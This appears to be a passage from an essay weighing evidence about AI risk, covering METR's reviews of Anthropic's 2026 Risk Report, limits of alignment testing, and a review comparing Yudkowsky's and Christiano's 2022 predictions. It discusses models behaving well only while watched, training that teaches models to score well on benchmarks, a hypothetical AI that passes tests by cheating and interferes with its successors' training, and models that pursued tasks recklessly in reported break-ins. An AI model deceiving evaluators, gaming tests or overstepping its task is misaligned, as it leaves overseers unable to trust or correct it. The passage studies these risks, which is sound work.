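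Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project both rely on the same METR findings, so updating again on either would be a mistake. Counting all three as independent evidence would multiply the odds by eight and give an explosion a 77% chance. Google DeepMind's October finding comes from a different company, so it warrants a separate update. If that finding is half as likely when an explosion is coming as when one isn't, it cancels METR's findings and returns the probability to 30%.

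Davidson adds that automating AI research would probably make progress two to three times as fast even without an explosion, and doubts that people could handle that either. A faster but steady pace leaves governments less time to agree on a halt, without giving one project the sudden, overwhelming lead it would need to stop the others.

### Whether alignment findings carry over

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment is unlikely, partly because experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones. Anthropic acknowledges that the relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. It also acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes, so they could behave well only while being watched.

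Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

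The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or cut it but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions after hearing the company's comments. The criticisms are therefore more credible than they would be if Anthropic had chosen what METR could publish.

Reassurance based on AI's limited abilities lasts only until AI improves, and METR was already struggling to measure those limits. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on the model's abilities. It still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate leading AI projects that take several weeks, partly because it prioritized poorly in open-ended research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that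 catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Better tests of alignment may not be ready in time. Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for testing whether powerful AI would try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training has made the models safer or just taught them to score well.

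Evidence would be more convincing if developers predicted how a new model would behave before training it, then let outsiders check the predictions. The methods that Chen and colleagues' agents found also worked on somewhat larger models, which is a small step in this direction. Some doubt would remain even after repeated success. Under Laplace's rule of succession, someone who starts with no idea of the success rate and sees n successes in a row should give the next attempt an (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of success, so five successful generations would give the sixth about an 86% chance. The rule also assumes that the next generation is like the earlier ones, and Yudkowsky denies this of the first AI able to kill everyone.

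### What four years have tested

Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin" and Christiano's reply both date from 2022, so people can compare them with what has happened since. In spring 2026, a LessWrong reviewer went through all 43 points of Yudkowsky's list and still agreed with most of them, but concluded that Christiano's predictions had matched the four years of progress better than Yudkowsky's.

Christiano expected developers to train AI on many short tasks, and he expected AI to become useful in ordinary technical work before it could overpower anyone. Both have happened. The reviewer thinks this widens the range of ways a fairly safe AI can help, because its work resembles its training and people supervise more of that work.

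One commenter replied that Christiano's record is not perfect either, citing a bet he lost to Yudkowsky about the International Mathematical Olympiad. The commenter also said that Christiano now gives only a 40% chance to a slow takeoff, which he defines as the world economy doubling in four years before first doubling in one year.

#### Predictions with a partial test

The reviewer thinks Yudkowsky's comparison with red and blue cars is wrong on the relevant point. Companies spend billions of dollars training AI in particular skills, and it improves at those skills much faster than at others. The reviewer argues that if learning one skill brought all the others, companies could train AI on mathematics alone and expect it to become good at law.

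Another commenter objected that narrow training improves a model only a little beyond its general level, and that large gains in one field usually come with gains in all of them. The skills improving fastest are also the wrong ones for Yudkowsky's purposes, since software engineering helps AI build better AI, while AI remains weak at the conceptual work that alignment needs. The evidence therefore counts against the claim that useful and dangerous abilities always arrive together, but does not show that developers can get only the useful ones.

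Yudkowsky also wrote that people could not check a plan powerful enough for a pivotal act. The reviewer answered that AI was already much better than the reviewer at security research in April 2026, yet the reviewer could have understood everything it did if given an explanation. The AI succeeded by working faster and more thoroughly. A commenter replied that this does not test the claim, because people might need months or years to understand machines designed to melt GPUs and be sure they would melt nothing else.

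On control, the reviewer notes that current AI agents generally accept new instructions mid-task without resisting. Yudkowsky expected this kind of obedience to be hard to achieve. The review appeared before that summer's break-ins, in which models pursued their tasks recklessly. Those models were not resisting correction, but the break-ins make the record look less reassuring than it did in the spring.

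#### Predictions without a test

Yudkowsky's central claims are that alignment methods will fail when AI becomes able to kill everyone and that people will get only one try. Nobody has tested these claims, because no AI has reached that level. The sudden leap in ability that he expected to expose many problems at once has not happened either. The reviewer treats its absence as a sign that progress will stay gradual enough for developers to improve their methods with each new model.

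A commenter disagreed, pointing out that danger can appear suddenly even if ability grows steadily. In the commenter's example, an AI starts 50 units below the level at which it could deceive its developers and gains one unit a month. For four years, every test correctly shows that it is harmless. It then crosses the threshold in an ordinary month, passes the tests by cheating and interferes with the training of its successors. Both sides would have expected the four years of good results, so those results would not show which side was right.

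This is the main reason they read the same record differently. Suppose what happened between 2022 and 2026 had a 90% chance under Christiano's view and only a 50% chance under Yudkowsky's. Someone who started out thinking the two views equally likely should now give Christiano's a 64% probability. But if Yudkowsky's view concerned only much stronger AI, those events may have had a 90% chance under his view too, and that person should still think the two equally likely.

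Yudkowsky's defenders rely on the second reading. He has compared himself to someone who knows where a rocket will land but can't predict its path. The reviewer finds this unconvincing because people who disagree with Yudkowsky about the landing have predicted the path quite well. The reviewer also complains that phrases such as "sufficiently powerful" let him sound specific without saying when his predictions should come true.

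The complaint is fair, but a vague prediction can still be correct. Christiano's success so far is weak evidence about AI far more capable than people. It is stronger evidence about whether AI becomes very useful before it becomes uncontrollable, the narrower question on which he and Yudkowsky disagree.

Predictions with dates would make later comparisons easier. A commenter found a question that Yudkowsky had posted on a forecasting site in September 2022, about whether researchers would find a useful pattern inside a language model by the end of 2026 whose meaning would have been unfamiliar to AI and cognitive scientists in 2006. Yudkowsky had bet the probability down to 25%. Even this question may be hard to settle, because people can disagree about what would have been unfamiliar. The commenter was also not sure which claim about AI Yudkowsky had meant it to test.
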